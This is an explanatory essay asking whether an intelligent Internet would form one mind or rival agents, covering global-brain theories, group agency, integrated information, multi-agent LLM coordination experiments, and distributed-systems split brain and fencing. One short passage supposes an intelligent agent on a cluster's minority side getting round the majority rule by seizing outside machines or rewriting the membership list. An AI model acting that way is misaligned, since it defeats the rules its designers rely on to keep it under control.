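# Whether an intelligent Internet would be one mind or several rivals, and whether the rivals would fight

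## Where the question comes from and what it asks

The global brain is the idea that the Internet, with or without its users, is or will one day become a single thinking system. A second idea, from science fiction, is that many separate artificial minds inhabit the network, each with its own aims. A single mind would have no rival on the network, but separate minds would share machines, power stations and cables, and might fight over them.

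### From the noosphere to the World Wide Brain

The idea of a single mind is older than the idea of several rivals. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen (2011) traces it to the comparison between a society and a living body, which is at least as old as Aristotle. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer based his sociology on that comparison but denied that a society has a mind of its own. He argued that one small part of an animal's body does the feeling and thinking, whereas consciousness in a society is spread among its members.

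Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, took the step that Spencer had refused. He held that evolution increases the connections between parts, and that consciousness increases with them. He thought the human brain was the furthest point so far. The noosphere, his word for the worldwide network of thought and communication, would come next, and the earth would end up "enclosed in a single thinking envelope". Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, updated this idea in 1982 and coined the term "global brain". Meditation had a much larger part in his version than computers did.

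Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also compared the number of neurons in a brain, which they put at about ten billion, with the roughly ten billion people the world would soon have. They argued that once communication among people became fast and dense enough, a new level of organisation ought to appear. Heylighen is one of the idea's main advocates, but he dismisses this argument. The usual count of neurons is nearer a hundred billion, and the comparison never explained how or why the new level would come about. His own proposal had a mechanism. In 1996 he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for a Web that learns from its users. Where many people follow the same sequence of links, the Web strengthens those links and eventually replaces the sequence with one direct link, much as synapses in a brain grow stronger with use. That would give humanity a better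 shared memory, but it is harder to see how it would give the Web any goals.

Heylighen also noticed that writers who treat society as an organism tend to ignore conflict inside it. Biologists have found that separate organisms rarely combine into a larger one, because members that take without giving can exploit the rest unless something restrains them. He concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism, a colony so integrated that it behaves as one organism.

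In the same year Heylighen founded the Global Brain Group, a discussion group for researchers, with Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was designing an intelligent program to run across the whole Web. Around that time, Goertzel wrote in an essay in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* that the group's members hardly disagreed. They all expected more intelligent parts to lead to a more intelligent whole.

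Goertzel wrote that many people imagine a future Net populated by artificial intelligences, and he named William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* as the most memorable portrayal. He thought this view was reasonable and compatible with his own, but he expected the Net itself to become the intelligent system, a "World Wide Brain". He described the Web as a home for ordinary AI programs, which each run on one computer or one local network. In the World Wide Brain, the Web would be the mind and these smaller programs would be components of it.

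Goertzel argued that such components would not combine into a Web mind on their own, because a mind needs "clever organization" as well as clever parts. Connecting an arbitrary population of intelligent agents would no more produce a Web mind than connecting random pieces of cortex would produce a working brain. So even the most confident advocate of the single mind thought it depended on a particular design, and a network of capable agents without that design would look like Gibson's. Goertzel expected the Web to grow into a largely autonomous intelligence within a couple of decades, which have now passed.

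He was also less sure of the boundary between a society and a mind than his slogan suggests. He thought it was fairly clear among humans but became "somewhat fuzzy" on the Web, where intelligent systems might be nested inside larger ones, each with its own model of itself. He even allowed for a global brain whose parts fail to communicate properly, which he called insanity and regarded as an engineering problem. One could also describe the same network as several minds that do not get along. In his later book, *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001), the Internet would be both a mind and a world inhabited by many kinds of digital life.

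James Sirois raises a third possibility in *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind* (*Philosophy Now*, 2020). He suggests that people may "fracture into several hive-minds" before any single global consciousness forms, and might even go back to being individuals afterwards. By a hive mind he means an awareness that arises from communication among individual minds and differs from each of them. He is writing about human minds joined by the Internet, and he makes the suggestion in one sentence, qualified with "perhaps", without proposing a mechanism. But the order would matter just as much for artificial minds. If several collective minds form first, a single one can arise only if they merge or one displaces the others.

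### One large machine is not yet one mind

People disagree about the global brain partly because they use the same words to make very different claims. The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to separate these claims in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, a post from about 2008. He hypothesized that all the computers online together form a superorganism. The members of a beehive lead fairly independent lives, but reproduction happens at the level of the colony. In what Kelly called the One Machine, learning would happen at the level of the whole. He divided his hypothesis into four claims, each stronger than the one before.

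| Level | The claim | What Kelly counted towards it |
|---|---|---|
| I | A manufactured superorganism | The network has a boundary (a device is inside while it communicates with the rest), consumes power, and grows |
| II | An autonomous one | Some degree of self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, self-improvement or control over its own goals |
| III | An autonomous and smart one | Cloud services that learn to spell, to translate and to predict what people will buy |
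| IV | An autonomous and conscious one | No accepted test; Kelly proposed a search for signals that nobody can explain |

Kelly thought hardly anyone would deny the first claim or affirm the last. He suspected that the One Machine had passed through the first two levels and was entering the third.

Accepting the first level concedes almost nothing, because a worldwide telephone system also has a boundary, uses power and grows, and nobody thinks it has a mind. All the argument is over the higher levels, where Kelly's own evidence fits a divided network at least as well as a united one. One of his examples of behaviour at the level of the whole is the denial-of-service attack, in which a master computer directs a hidden network of hijacked machines, sometimes as many as a million, to flood a target with requests until it goes offline. This is large-scale behaviour, but it is also one part of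 the network attacking another on the orders of whoever controls the master computer.

The case for the third level has the same problem. Kelly treated the online services of Google, Amazon, Yahoo and Microsoft as one creature, "el Goog", which seeks energy, money and clever employees as an animal seeks food. But these companies ran separate data centres and competed for the same customers, so if their systems were getting smarter, there were several smart systems rather than one. For the fourth level, Kelly cited a 2002 analysis of some 300 million packets of Internet traffic, in which about 5 per cent of the malformed packets had no known origin. He wondered whether such packets might be signals from the network itself. Undiagnosed bugs are a more likely explanation, which he also mentioned.

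In another post on his blog, The Technium, Kelly expects people to meet many machine intelligences on earth and says one of them may be global. On that view, a planetary mind could exist alongside other machine minds.

### Intelligence that emerges and intelligence that people install

A more basic objection is that connections alone will not produce even one mind. In *Confusions of the hive mind*, a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2009) attacked the expectation that large-scale intelligence will emerge from the Internet's links. He argued that people try so hard to make an algorithm look smart, sometimes making themselves stupider in the process, that nobody can separate what the machine has achieved from how far its users have lowered their standards. If a collective intelligence did appear, he wrote, we could never tell whether it was really there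 or whether we had "collectively become idiots". He added that the supposed global brain contains only what people have uploaded. In his view, those who see a new mind in it are mistaking the work of millions of unpaid and often anonymous people for that mind, and he feared that this mistake would deprive those contributors of their living.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Slate (2012) that the Internet has the right sort of connectivity to be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought it very improbable that the Internet would happen to share the features that make a brain conscious, because evolution organised the brain's connections for specific purposes and engineers built the Internet for quite different ones. Dennett was talking about consciousness, which is a stronger condition than intelligence, but his point about organisation applies to intelligence too. Goertzel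 had made the same point about random pieces of cortex.

These objections are strong against the idea that a mind would emerge by itself from a large enough network, but much weaker against the current approach, in which developers train capable AI agents, write their instructions and deliberately give them access to other computers. The intelligence is in the program, so it doesn't have to emerge from the network. Lanier's warning about credulous users still applies, but with less force when others can check an agent's work, for example by running the software it wrote.

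In an early proposal of this kind, Mark Humphrys wanted people to put "Mind servers" on the Internet, programs that receive a description of a situation and return an action. One such server could call others, and a special type could adjudicate among several and pass on a single answer. The whole society would look like one Mind server to a person querying it, even though its builder would see several minds.

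The deliberate route also changes which outcome needs explaining. In the emergence story, the intelligence starts out as one mind, so a split would need explaining. If many owners put many agents on the network, each with its own instructions, the network starts out divided, and anyone who predicts a single mind has to explain how the agents would come together.

### Two programs on one processor

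A small example is enough to define the terms. A computer has one processor, which can run one program at a time, and it has two programs loaded, one that renders a film and one that forecasts the weather. Each needs forty minutes of processor time within the next hour.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions over time. A program that renders a film by going through the same steps whatever happens is not an agent. It would be one if its task were to have the film ready within the hour by whatever means it found, and it checked its progress, lowered the picture quality when it fell behind, requested a higher priority from the operating system, or moved some of the work to another computer. This would be true whether or not it had any experiences.

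An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions and memory. The film program and the weather program could be two instances of the same model, given different jobs. Their shared origin does not determine what each one pursues, so it is not enough reason to count them as one agent.

Two agents compete when one's gain of a resource leaves less for the other. The two programs need eighty minutes in total and the hour has only sixty, so every minute given to the film leaves less time for the forecast. They can compete without hostility. If the operating system alternates between them, each gets thirty minutes and both finish late. Two agents are in conflict when one accepts a loss or risk to damage, block or displace the other. The film program enters into conflict if it shuts down the forecast, or fills the disk so that the forecast cannot save its results. It might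 use up processor time on the attack, or risk an administrator noticing and removing it.

The large question, whether an intelligent Internet would be at war with itself, can now come apart into four smaller ones.

1. Are there several agents? The answer depends on the tests of unity that one adopts, and a network may pass some of them and fail others.

2. Do their goals clash? Different goals often do not. The film and the forecast have nothing to do with each other, and the two programs get in each other's way only because they share a processor. Identical instructions, on the other hand, can put two instances at odds. If both have the instruction "finish your own job first", at most one can succeed. If both have the instruction "get the forecast out", either can give way to the other and lose nothing.

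3. Is something scarce? A second processor would end the dispute between the two programs. On the Internet the answer varies with the resource. Heylighen points out that knowledge does not diminish when people share it, and he rests much of his hope for a cooperative network on that fact. Machines, energy and bandwidth do not have this property, and an agent that does better with more computing may never reach the point of having enough.

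4. Is fighting better for them than a deal? A fight uses up some of what the parties are fighting over. The two programs could agree that the film runs for the first forty minutes and the forecast has the next forty, with twenty minutes' delay for one of them, and both might prefer this to an even chance of being shut down. Whether they reach such an agreement depends on what each knows about the other and on whether either can rely on the other to stop when its turn is over.

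A deliberate war over resources requires a yes to all four questions, and most writers of stories about warring machine minds assume those answers without argument. Agents can also misjudge the fourth question and fight when a deal would have served them better. If they do fight, the rivals might persist, or one might become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The rivals of the second picture would then have given way to the single mind of the first.

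## What would make a network one mind rather than several

The Internet doesn't divide into agents as clearly as two separately written programs on one processor do. One AI service may run on thousands of machines, one machine may run parts of several services, and agents with different owners may briefly work together. People use different tests for whether a system is one mind: coherent goals and beliefs, tight causal connection between the parts, or a measurable gain from combining the parts. These tests can give different counts for the same network.

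### Consistent members and an inconsistent group

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known account of when a group is itself an agent. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and uses those beliefs to pursue its goals. Their simplest example is a small robot that finds cylinders lying on a table and sets them upright. A court or a company can also be an agent if its beliefs and goals are coherent enough to guide action.

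List and Pettit showed that a group can lack this coherence even when every member is consistent and the group follows the majority. Suppose three agents run a large computation together, and all of them accept that they should move it to another data centre if, and only if, the centre has spare capacity and the link to it is reliable.

| | Spare capacity? | Reliable link? | Move the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
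| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not, because the group accepts both conditions and rejects the move that follows from them. A and B form the majority that accepts the spare capacity condition, while A and C form the majority that accepts the link condition. Only A accepts both, so B and C outvote A on the move.

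If three agents each formed their two opinions by tossing a coin, six of the sixty-four possible combinations would produce the paradox, and in very large groups the proportion approaches one in four. Large majorities can prevent it. If more than three quarters of the agents accept each condition, more than half must accept both. With ten conditions, each would need more than 95 per cent support to guarantee that more than half the agents accept all ten.

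In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, work for any consistent opinions the members hold, and always give complete and consistent results. To be consistent, a group has to drop at least one of the other requirements. It could let one member decide everything, or it could vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from them. In the second case, the job moves even though two of the three agents oppose the move. List and Pettit think groups of this second kind have the better claim to be agents, because the group's view on a question can no longer be inferred from what most members think about it.

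The Internet as a whole is not an agent by this standard, because nothing on it collects the judgements of its parts, notices contradictions and resolves them. One company's services might qualify if they all followed a common procedure for doing this. They might qualify only partly if they were consistent about most things but not all, or if message delays made them temporarily inconsistent.

### One mind from competing parts

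A coherent agent can have parts with different goals. Humphrys (2001), in *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, designed his Mind servers for this case. He expected their authors to disagree about how to build AI, so the servers would be unable to interpret one another's goals, and the server choosing among them could not compare the reasons for their suggestions. If it received only a list of suggested actions, it could do little more than pick the most popular one.

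So Humphrys had each Mind server send numbers. A Q-value expresses how good an action is for that server's own goal. A W-value expresses how much the server stands to lose if it does not get its way, and one way to calculate it is

W = Q(the action it wants) − Q(the action that will happen otherwise).

Suppose a robot's battery is low, and one server is designed to make it clean the floor while another is designed to keep it charged. The cleaning server rates cleaning at 0.95 and recharging at 0.90, because a charged robot can clean later. Its W-value is the difference, 0.05. The battery server rates recharging at 0.80 and cleaning at 0.10, so its W-value is 0.70. If the adjudicator goes by W-values, the robot recharges, even though the highest rating was for cleaning.

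Humphrys described the arrangement as multiple minds solving multiple problems in one body. The unity comes from the adjudicator and would last only as long as the servers accepted its decisions and reported their W-values accurately. A server that exaggerated its W-value could win every time, unless it had to give something up to win. Humphrys thought his network could run several schemes, including an economy in which the adjudicator redistributes payments among the servers.

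His design also makes it hard to say where one mind ends. A Mind server may take part in many runs for different clients at once, so every run has its own identifying number. The same program could therefore be part of hundreds of minds. List and Pettit would accept this, since a person can sit on several committees. But if the minds are conscious, they cannot share parts in this way, according to a prominent theory.

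### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory gives a strict rule for where one mind ends and another begins, although it is a theory of consciousness and so concerns minds in a narrower sense than the one needed for counting rivals. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start with a set of parts that affect one another, such as neurons or logic gates, and ask how far its present state constrains its possible past and future states. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much of this causal structure disappears when the set is cut in two at the place where a cut makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the set is two things rather than one. Influence has to run both ways, so a camera that sends pictures to a computer and receives nothing back cannot form an integrated whole with it.

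Many overlapping sets of elements can have a Φ above zero. Under the exclusion rule, the set with the highest Φ is conscious, and no set that shares elements with it can be. Tononi and Koch give the example of five elements, A to E. If ABC has the highest Φ, neither AB nor ABCDE is conscious. They argue on grounds of economy that an element's causal contribution should count only once, and it would count several times if the element belonged to several conscious systems.

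Under the rule, the number of minds changes suddenly even when the connections change gradually. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if one gradually reduced the traffic through them, at some point a tiny further reduction would split one experience into two.

Philosophy Now's *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that, under exclusion, the part of a brain that supports consciousness must have a higher Φ than any larger system containing it, including a human society or the Internet. A global brain with people as its parts could therefore be conscious only if it became more integrated than the brains inside it, and at that point the people would stop being conscious. An Internet made only of machines would not need a higher Φ than human brains. But Tononi and Koch conclude that digital computers would experience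 next to nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain, because in the theory consciousness depends on causal links between physical components, not on what the program computes. They also deny that aggregates, such as groups of people, are conscious. Both conclusions count against a network of ordinary computers being conscious, although according to Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, Koch has at times considered the idea that the Internet might become conscious.

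Nobody can calculate whether an intelligent Internet would be one mind or several. The number of sets of parts to compare doubles with each part added, and Tononi and Koch concede that they cannot determine Φ precisely for any realistic system.

It is also unclear whether exclusion is true or merely convenient. Some such rule seems necessary. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, point out that a measure of consciousness that gives the right result for a brain will tend to find further minds in parts of that brain, in the brain plus irrelevant attachments, and in arbitrary collections of brains. They call the last of these the hive mind problem. Exclusion gets rid of the surplus minds, but it also implies that if a crowd became very slightly more integrated than its members, everyone in it would lose consciousness, though they might carry on talking much as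 before.

Fekete and colleagues also consider the less drastic method of applying a measure to every subset of a system and looking for peaks. An intact brain should show one peak that spans most of it, and a divided brain might show two. Because nobody can check from outside how many experiences there are, they would hesitate to trust the result in unfamiliar cases, and the Internet is a very unfamiliar case.

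### Minds inside larger minds

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a very different conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Most materialists, who think that minds are entirely physical, accept that rabbits are conscious and would say the same of intelligent aliens, so they cannot claim that consciousness requires a human body. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. If these creatures behaved as intelligently as we do, it would be prejudice to deny them consciousness because their parts were separated or were themselves alive.

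But then it is hard to see what disqualifies the United States from being conscious. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and as a country it responds to threats, monitors itself and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel claims only that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, and a reader could treat that conclusion as a reason to doubt materialism. He also considers rules against one conscious being existing inside another, including exclusion, and finds them poorly justified.

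His reasoning applies about equally well to the Internet, but it doesn't help much with counting minds. If a conscious thing can contain other conscious things, the Internet, the countries that use it, the companies that run it and the people typing on it could all be conscious at once. So even if his reasoning persuades a reader that the Internet is conscious, it gives them no reason to think it would be the only mind there.

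In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) presents a Global Brain Argument that does not involve consciousness. It has three substantive premises. The first is that AI systems come to exceed people in at least some respects, as she thinks large language models already do. The second is that at least one such system acquires an integrated, worldwide presence on the Internet that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. The third is that people enter into feedback loops with that system, as users of social media do now. She concludes that those people become parts of a global brain. She thinks the first and third premises are already true and expects the second to come true within five to ten years.

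Schneider's global brain is a single thing because it is a complex adaptive system, whose elements learn, influence one another and adjust together to disturbances without anyone directing the whole system. An economy and a flock of birds also meet this condition. This is a loose kind of unity, so she writes of "one or more" global brains. Alphabet's linked services might grow into one. She also warns that services from competing companies could organise themselves into alliances or warring factions.

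She also raises a practical difficulty she calls the network identification problem. Several AI networks may use the same app for different purposes, and some participants may be hidden, so even specialists may not be able to tell where a network begins and ends. A person could be part of several global brains without knowing how many. One clue she mentions is that parts lose options when they join a whole, as cells do when they form an animal. An agent that can leave at any time and take its data has lost few options.

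### Measuring what a group adds

One can partly measure whether a group is more than a crowd, at least on a small scale. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did so with a guessing game. In the main experiment, ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or see one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents that reason identically do badly at this, because some have to keep their guesses while others change theirs. If all ten guess the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten, and if they all raise or lower their guesses together, the total keeps swinging past the target.

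Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together and none provides alone. If somebody tosses two coins and asks whether they match, seeing one coin is no help at all, but seeing both settles it. The opposite is redundancy, where one part merely repeats what another has already provided. Riedl's most direct test of the whole group was the score

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next).

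Here V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added up.

There were 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. After correction for bias, the scores were above zero in all three conditions (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.02). However, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups individually passed the usual 5 per cent significance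 test, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so it can't show that any particular group is a collective.

Synergy also differed from coordination. In the first two conditions, the guesses of any three agents together did not reliably predict the group's next error. When the agents were told to think about the others, the guesses did predict it (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), and Riedl describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units. Even then, adding a third agent to the most informative pair improved the prediction almost not at all. The agents had mostly aligned themselves with the shared feedback.

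The integrated groups were not clearly better at the game, since success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Results were broadly similar with three other models, but the small Llama 8B mostly failed to break out of the swings. These results come from one artificial task, and Riedl cautions that synergy is not a sign of consciousness or sophisticated thought, because it also appears in very simple systems.

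Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish two things people mean when they call a system integrated, and the difference matters for counting minds. One is redundancy, or integration as oneness, where the parts all carry the same information, and the other is synergy, or integration as cooperation, where the parts contribute different things that only make sense together. A million copies of a program that all did the same thing would be highly redundant but not at all synergistic. They would also be hard to destroy, whereas losing one part can wreck a synergistic system.

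Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the result depends on the analyst's choice of parts, outcome and timescale. It also depends on the formula. Riedl's score penalises redundancy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) corrects for this. With the full correction, a simulated flock scores highest when its movement is most rigid, rather than at an intermediate degree of order, as it does without the correction.

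A more practical test is whether a group achieves more than its members could by working apart. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) compared groups of agents with independent copies that used the same amount of computation. By its strictest standard, the independent copies succeed if any one of them finds the right answer. No vote or judge choosing among those answers could do better, so a group that beats this standard must owe its success to what its members told one another.

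With a mid-sized model, groups beat it by about a third when each agent held only some of the facts and passed them on. When all the agents had the same information, existing methods of organising them could not beat a majority vote. In another experiment, each agent could read one message or give that allowance to another agent. Identical agents concentrated the allowances in a few members, which became hubs, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. These results fit Riedl and Rosas's argument about copies, because agents built on the same model can still contribute different things once they have different facts or roles.

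### One network, several counts

A company might run a thousand copies of one model in several countries, each with its own job, and use a coordinating program to settle disputes between them. By List and Pettit's standard, this system is one agent as long as the coordinator keeps the decisions consistent and the copies comply. If integrated information theory is right, the system has hardly any consciousness. A materialist persuaded by Schwitzgebel might find a mind in the whole and perhaps another in each copy. The system's synergy could be high when the copies combine different facts and close to zero when they all repeat the same search.

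If the coordinator then broke down, the copies would probably contradict one another on a few matters at first, and later on more. Only the exclusion rule implies an exact moment at which one mind becomes several. By the other tests, unity comes in degrees, and a network can have much of one kind and little of another.

Coherence of goals is the most useful of these tests for predicting a fight. Two programs that struggle for control of a machine react to each other at every step, so their combined state may predict what happens next much better than the state of either one. A measure of synergy could therefore give them a high score, as it could for two close partners. Riedl's experiment did not have to distinguish rivals from partners, because all ten agents were trying to hit the same number.

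## How a single distributed system splits into rivals

Suppose one coordinating program keeps agents in several countries working towards the same goals. The system stays coherent only as long as the coordinator's decisions reach the agents in time. Messages between countries always take time, and some never arrive.

### Distance and the speed of thought

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a message takes at least 0.1 seconds to get there, and the reply takes as long again. A 3 gigahertz processor runs 300 million cycles in 0.1 seconds. A signal between two machines connected by 200 metres of cable in one data centre takes a millionth of a second, or 3,000 cycles.

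Faster processors make this worse, because each machine could do more work while it waits. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of the physical limits on very large computing minds, expressed the problem as a ratio:

S = length of the system ÷ (speed of its signals × time taken by one step)

S is roughly the number of steps one part can complete while a signal crosses the system. For a human brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of a thousandth of a second, which gives an S of about 1. He estimated S at 0.001 to 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999 and about 3 for the Internet.

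The value of S for the Internet depends on what counts as a step. Sandberg's numbers give an S of 3 if a step lasts about a millisecond. If a step is one processor cycle, S between opposite sides of the Earth is 300 million. But if a step is a decision that takes an AI agent ten seconds, S is only 0.01, and distance makes little difference. Delay would therefore separate very fast agents much more than slow ones.

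Sandberg also estimated how large a mind could be before signal delays slowed it down. A human mind acts as a whole over a few hundred milliseconds, so he calculated that a human-like software mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres if its signals moved at the full speed of light. Signals travel more slowly in fibre, where the limit would be about 20,000 kilometres, just enough to reach the far side of the Earth. By the same arithmetic, a mind that thought a thousand times faster would have to fit within about 20 kilometres, the width of a city, or slow down to keep its parts in step.

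Two imaginary computers in Sandberg's appendix show how much computing speed affects how dispersed a system is. Zeus is a sphere of nearly solid diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Chronos is a ball of nuclear matter about 100 kilometres in size, and it computes with nuclear reactions, which are far faster than electronics. S is about 4 × 10¹⁰ for Zeus and 3 × 10²⁰ for Chronos, so Chronos is far more dispersed even though it is much smaller.

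Sandberg conjectured that a mind could be much larger than a human's and still be unified at the top if it had more levels. People react quickly even though their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own and slower systems intervene to regulate them. The conscious mind then attributes the faster systems' actions to itself, and still experiences itself as one. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post on Sandberg's blog, gives delays of up to 100 milliseconds in a brain whose neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. The delay can therefore be up to ten times the shortest interval between firings, which suggests that a mind can tolerate some internal delay.

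This arrangement works for decisions that can wait for the slow level. If two distant parts must each act within a millisecond, and both actions affect the same thing, no instruction from the slow level can arrive in time. Each part has to act on the last information it received, which may be out of date.

### Agreement when silence is ambiguous

Waiting does not always end in agreement. Consensus is the problem of getting several machines to settle on one answer, such as which of them is in charge, even though some may fail. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that, under certain conditions, no fixed procedure can guarantee consensus.

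Each machine in their model starts with a vote of 0 or 1. All the machines that reach a decision must reach the same one, and they cannot change it afterwards. Every message arrives intact but may take any length of time. The machines have no clocks for setting deadlines. At most one machine may stop working, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is just very slow.

The proof has two steps. First, possible sets of starting votes can be arranged in a row so that each set differs from the next by one machine's vote, with a set that leads to 0 at one end and a set that leads to 1 at the other. If every set had a fixed outcome, two neighbouring sets would lead to different outcomes. But the machine that votes differently might stop before it sends anything. The remaining machines would then be in the same position in both cases and would have to decide the same way. So the outcome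 of at least one of the two sets is not fixed.

Second, Fischer and colleagues showed that when the outcome is open, any message can be delivered through some order of events that keeps the outcome open. If this happens repeatedly, every message gets through but the machines never decide.

Fischer and colleagues noted that their result does not make consensus impossible in practice, since the unlucky order of messages would have to continue forever. Procedures can avoid the problem by making some choices at random, or by assuming that messages usually arrive within a certain time. Many systems use a timeout, after which they treat a machine that has not responded as failed. But the machine may only have been slow, in which case two machines may soon be doing its job.

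A partition is a break that leaves the parts of a network running but unable to communicate. If a machine receives a request to change a shared record during a partition, it can refuse, which makes the service unavailable, or accept, which risks a contradiction between the two sides. Engineers call this trade-off the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. The choice can vary by request, so a machine might keep accepting harmless changes and postpone any that it could not undo later.

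### Five machines and a broken link

Suppose five machines, A to E, keep identical copies of a list that assigns jobs to computers. Engineers call such a group a cluster. A is the leader, so it receives every change to the list and passes it to the others. Then the link connecting A and B to C, D and E fails.

Many clusters treat a change as final only after a majority of the machines have accepted it. Suppose a cluster has five machines, led by A, and a broken link separates A and B from C, D and E. When C, D and E have received nothing from A for a set time, C requests votes to replace it and becomes leader with three votes, including its own. A still acts as leader on its own side, but only B can confirm its changes, so none of them becomes final. When the link returns, A receives a message showing that there has been a later election, and it steps down. The rule works because any two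 groups of three drawn from the same five machines share at least one member, which has a record of what the earlier group decided.

Without the rule, A stays leader of two machines while C becomes leader of three. One computer on the list is free. A assigns it to render a film, and C assigns it to forecast the weather. Each assignment is valid on the side that made it, and neither side has a record of the other's. Engineers call this split brain.

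| How the five machines divide | With the majority rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three and two | The three continue and the two wait | Two leaders |
| Four and one | The four continue and the one waits | Two leaders |
| Two, two and one | All five wait | Three leaders |

The majority rule keeps the system united by making some machines wait, and sometimes all of them. A database program on the smaller side waits because its code allows nothing else. An intelligent agent there might find other ways to pursue its goal, such as asking for machines outside the cluster or changing the list of members to give its side a majority. To rely on the rule, designers would also have to make sure that the agent followed it.

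### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

A majority vote does not always keep the two sides' records the same. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, routine maintenance at GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, cut the connection between a network hub and the main data centre, both on the East Coast of the United States. The connection returned after 43 seconds, but the disruption to the service lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

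Each of GitHub's databases had a primary copy, which accepted changes, and many replicas. Copies of a program named Orchestrator, running in different places, chose the primary by majority vote. During the break, the Orchestrator copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and made databases on the West Coast the new primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately began sending changes there.

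But the East Coast databases had accepted several seconds of changes that had not yet reached the West Coast. One of the busiest clusters had 954 of these changes. Each coast's databases now had entries that the other's lacked, so the engineers could not safely switch back. By the time they were working out how to do so, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes.

Distance then became a problem too, because applications on the East Coast could not cope with a cross-country round trip for most of their database calls. GitHub decided to protect the data even if this made the site unusable for many people. Staff paused some services and restored several terabytes from backups, while more than five million notifications to other websites built up in a queue. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, although staff had to reconcile some changes by hand.

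The election had worked as configured, since only one side had a majority. But the databases could accept a change before a majority of the copies had it, so the copies could end up with different histories even when only one leader was chosen. GitHub's main technical fix was to stop Orchestrator from moving primary databases between regions.

A cluster can also split without a broken cable. GitHub (2020) traced a disruption of two hours and 32 minutes to an upgrade of ZooKeeper, software that helps other programs coordinate. Staff had added new machines too quickly, and the cluster elected a second leader, which created a second cluster. Majorities are guaranteed to overlap only if everyone counts the same members, so three machines from one group of five may not overlap with three from a different group. An intelligent network that continually added and dropped machines would have to solve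 this problem.

### Shutting off the other half

A machine that has stopped responding may still be running, so engineers often give one part of a cluster the power to disable another. Red Hat's *Fencing*, a chapter of the manual for the cluster software Pacemaker, explains how this works. The usual method is to cut the other machine's power, which engineers call STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". Another is to cut its access to the network or to a shared disk.

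If two machines use the same Internet address, data goes to one or the other at random and the address becomes useless. If both write to the same database, they may corrupt it. A fencing device prevents this by shutting down one machine, the target, or cutting off its access to shared resources. Since a power cut and a lost connection look the same from outside, the device must not depend on the same network as the cluster, and at least one device must not share its target's power supply. It must also work without the target's help, because the target may be malfunctioning.

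In general, only a side with a majority may fence machines on the other side, while a smaller side may fence only its own members. This rule fails when there are just two machines, because a broken link leaves each with half the votes. If the settings let them ignore the majority requirement, each may try to shut the other off at the same time. Red Hat suggests delaying the fencing of one machine, for example by five seconds, so that this machine survives.

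Turning fencing off to avoid such fights makes things worse. Red Hat's *Support Policies for RHEL High Availability Clusters* warns that without fencing, a network split in a two-machine cluster is guaranteed to cause split brain. *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster*, from the software company SUSE, requires at least one fencing device in every cluster the company supports and recommends two or three for critical work.

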